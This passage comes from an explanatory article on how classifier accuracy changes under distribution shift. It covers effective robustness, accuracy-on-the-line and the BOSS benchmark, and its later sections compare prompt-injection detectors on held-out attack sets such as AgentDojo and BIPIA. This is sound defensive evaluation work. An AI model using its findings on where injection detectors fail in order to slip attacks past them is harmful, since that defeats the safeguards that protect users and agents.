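| Strong | 90 | 80 | 10 | 77.9 | +2.1 |

Guessing has the smallest gap. The weak detector has the next smallest because its in-distribution accuracy was only 10 points above guessing, so it could not drop far before reaching that level. Its accuracy on the slice is slightly lower than expected from its in-distribution accuracy, while the strong detector does better than expected despite having twice the gap.

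The detector with the highest effective robustness isn't the most useful one either. The middling detector is furthest above the line, but the strong one labels more of the slice correctly. Effective robustness suits Taori and colleagues' purpose, which is to find out whether a training method helps on new data beyond what higher ordinary accuracy would bring. But they also require a second measure, the change in a given model's accuracy on the shifted set when the method is applied. For example, training on deliberately distorted images gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of difficult video frames, but it made models of one standard design 8.5 points less accurate on those frames.

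### When the relation fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Classifiers that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

A better in-distribution score can even go with a worse score elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on the same tissue images and on several other datasets, including one of research papers from different years. The likely cause is a shortcut that misleads on the new data, so relying on it more raises the in-distribution score and lowers the other. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such cases because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. In experiments with images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that wrong training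 labels combined with a misleading feature could also turn a positive relation between the two scores negative.

If higher in-distribution scores go with lower scores elsewhere, stopping training when the in-distribution validation score peaks will select a version that is worse on new text. The developer can't use the final test slices to choose a better version, but can set aside another outside dataset for that purpose.

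Miller and colleagues explain the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores with a mathematical model in which the distribution shift does not depend on the classifiers. The relationship can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift.

### Is there a line for text?

Question answering gives the closest parallel to the image results. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other datasets. Among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, the relation between SQuAD score and score on the other datasets was the same regardless of model design. Models that received only instructions or a few examples in the prompt scored much higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned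 models with similar SQuAD scores. The best model given examples did about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the accuracies of fine-tuned versions of different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also fell on the same line in text classification. The paper uses this to estimate accuracy on an unlabeled slice. When accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of classifiers agree tend to follow the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. The developer fits the line to the agreement rates and uses it to convert in-distribution accuracy into predicted accuracy on the slice.

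On one shift between two collections of sentence pairs, the predictions were off by an average of 11.7% of the true accuracy. That is about 9 points at a true accuracy of 80%, as large as many of the gaps a developer would want to measure. The error rose to about 15% when the classifiers differed only in the order or selection of their training texts. The method is therefore a rough guide for deciding which slices to label first.

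Yuan and colleagues found three patterns when they plotted the two scores for fine-tuned models on BOSS:

- On some pairs of datasets, the slice score rises in a straight line with the in-distribution score.
- On others, the line has a bend. The slice score rises slowly at first, then quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the actual task later.
- When the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, the plot is mostly V-shaped. The slice score falls before it rises, perhaps because middling models become better at spotting shared words, which misleads them on the slice.

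One pair of datasets fit none of these patterns. Among classifiers trained on Civil Comments, those with better in-distribution scores tended to score worse on AdvCivil, a set of toxic and harmless comments built to fool classifiers. Of all the BOSS results, this one comes closest to the conditions a filter faces when attackers try to fool it.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a classifier that does better than expected on one outside dataset also does so on others. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge sentence pairs, and tested them on seven outside datasets throughout training. For each outside dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts its score from the in-distribution score, then checked whether the prediction errors on different datasets were correlated. The correlation was positive for some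 pairs of datasets and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could change with the model.

The final scores show the same inconsistency. After training on one collection, the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0% on that collection's test set and the largest OPT model scored 96.1%. OPT led by 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, a set of science questions, but OLMo2 led by 69.6% to 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. Either of these two sets alone would have misleadingly suggested that one model generalises much better than the other. The models learned from at most 128 examples, though, so classifiers trained on full datasets may behave more consistently.

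### BOSS: robustness methods and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to improve robustness. EDA makes random edits to the training texts, and FreeLB slightly alters the model's internal representation of them. Focal loss gives hard examples more weight, and label smoothing discourages extreme confidence. The fifth is an ensemble method designed to keep a classifier from relying on known shortcuts. The table shows sentiment accuracy for classifiers trained on Amazon reviews. The averages and gaps are calculated from the published scores.

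| Training method | Amazon (%) | Average of the three slices (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.94 | 57.48 | 33.46 |
| EDA | 91.66 | 56.74 | 34.92 |
| FreeLB | 91.39 | 57.49 | 33.90 |
| Focal loss | 91.02 | 57.69 | 33.33 |
| Label smoothing | 90.19 | 56.62 | 33.57 |
| Ensemble | 50.72 | 53.39 | −2.67 |

The ensemble has by far the smallest gap, but it is the worst classifier in the table because it lost 40 points on Amazon reviews and also did worse on two of the three slices. The other methods perform about the same as plain fine-tuning. Across all five BOSS tasks, only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. Fomin's seven remedies for prompt-attack detectors had similarly small effects.

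Prompted language models differed much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given only instructions, scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews, 5 points lower than the fine-tuned classifier, but averaged 73.3% on the three slices, almost 16 points higher. On toxicity, it scored 12.5 points lower than the fine-tuned classifier on Civil Comments but averaged 9 points higher on the slices, despite scoring almost 10 points lower on one of them, Implicit Hate.

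The comparison favours the prompted models in two ways. Yuan and colleagues chose the slices partly because a fine-tuned T5 did badly on them, and the fine-tuned classifier here is also a T5. They also warn that the language models may have seen the test sets in pretraining. Still, Calderon and colleagues found a similar reversal on aspect-based sentiment, where the best fine-tuned model was far ahead of GPT-4 on familiar domains but slightly behind on unfamiliar ones.

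The in-distribution half of the result also holds against later models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small fine-tuned classifiers matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. A developer who looked only at such benchmarks would have little reason to consider a prompted model, even for text that it might classify better.

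### Classifiers that all score above 0.99

Prompt-attack detectors often have nearly perfect in-distribution scores, so those scores are almost useless for choosing between detectors. For example, the detectors that Fomin built on four language models had nearly equal in-distribution scores but differed by up to nine AUROC points on held-out datasets.

Even a perfect linear fit would be of limited help here, because the rescaling magnifies small errors near 100%. Suppose a detector gets 1,990 of 2,000 in-distribution texts right, or 99.5%, with a Wilson interval from 99.1% to 99.7%. On the invented line above, the ends of that interval correspond to 92.1% and 95.2% on the slice, so about half a point of sampling uncertainty in-distribution becomes about three points on the slice. A few wrong labels in the test set would have a similar effect.

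Real detectors also stray much further from any line. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, compared five designs of prompt-attack detector, all of which use Llama-3.1-8B's activations. All five exceeded 99% accuracy in cross-validation on a pool of 29 datasets. The researchers then held out each dataset in turn and kept the threshold at 0.5:

| What the detector reads | Accuracy, all 29 held-out datasets (%) | AgentDojo (%) | BIPIA (%) |
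|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one position | 77.5 | 21.7 | 40.4 |
| Average of the last 16 positions | 80.0 | 53.2 | 55.5 |
| Whole message, plain average | 79.8 | 84.0 | 32.9 |
| Whole message, weighted average | 81.0 | 77.5 | 36.7 |
| Whole message, highest values | 82.1 | 28.4 | 58.5 |

The best design on AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents, is the worst on BIPIA. Both datasets are almost all attacks, so these figures are close to detection rates and barely measure false alarms. The best design overall also depends on the metric. The last design has the highest accuracy, the weighted average has the highest mean AUROC within datasets (0.918), and the average of 16 positions has the highest pooled AUROC (0.845).

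When every in-distribution score is between 99% and 100%, the gap is within one point of 100% minus the slice score. Ranking by gap is then harmless, but it provides no information beyond the slice scores.

### What to report when choosing a classifier

The most useful table for choosing a classifier gives each candidate's absolute scores on each slice. For detectors, these are the detection rate and the false-positive rate, with thresholds set so that all candidates flag the same share of benign texts. The developer should test all candidates on the same texts, which allows a paired test. Rankings without such tests often overstate the differences. *Show, Don't TELL*, a May 2026 comparison of detectors of AI-written text on 5,000 passages, used paired tests and found that many differences among the detectors ranked seventh to eleventh were not significant.

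An overall ranking also doesn't show where a lower-ranked classifier would be the better choice. In the same comparison, one detector had a perfect AUROC on financial text but ranked thirteenth overall. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) found that rankings changed substantially with the domain and the metric. One detector it tested ranked fourth by F1, fifth by AUROC and eighth by accuracy on the same 32,000 texts.

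Absolute scores are even more important for ready-made classifiers with different training data, since each has its own in-distribution test set. Shen and colleagues' detectors trained on MAGE and MIRAGE had nearly the same AUROC on their own test sets, but the MIRAGE detector scored far higher on FAID. The in-distribution scores came from different texts, so neither they nor the gaps measured from them are directly comparable. Effective robustness has the same weakness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that the apparent advantage of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions, disappeared once the evaluation accounted for differences in training data.

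The gap is still worth reporting beside the absolute scores because it can help diagnose why a detector misses attacks. If two detectors both catch 80% of the attacks in a slice, but one catches 98% of in-distribution attacks and the other 82%, the first does much worse on the slice than on familiar text. Adding examples like those in the slice to its training data may recover some of the difference. The second detector misses almost as many in-distribution attacks, so its developer should first find out why it does badly on familiar text.
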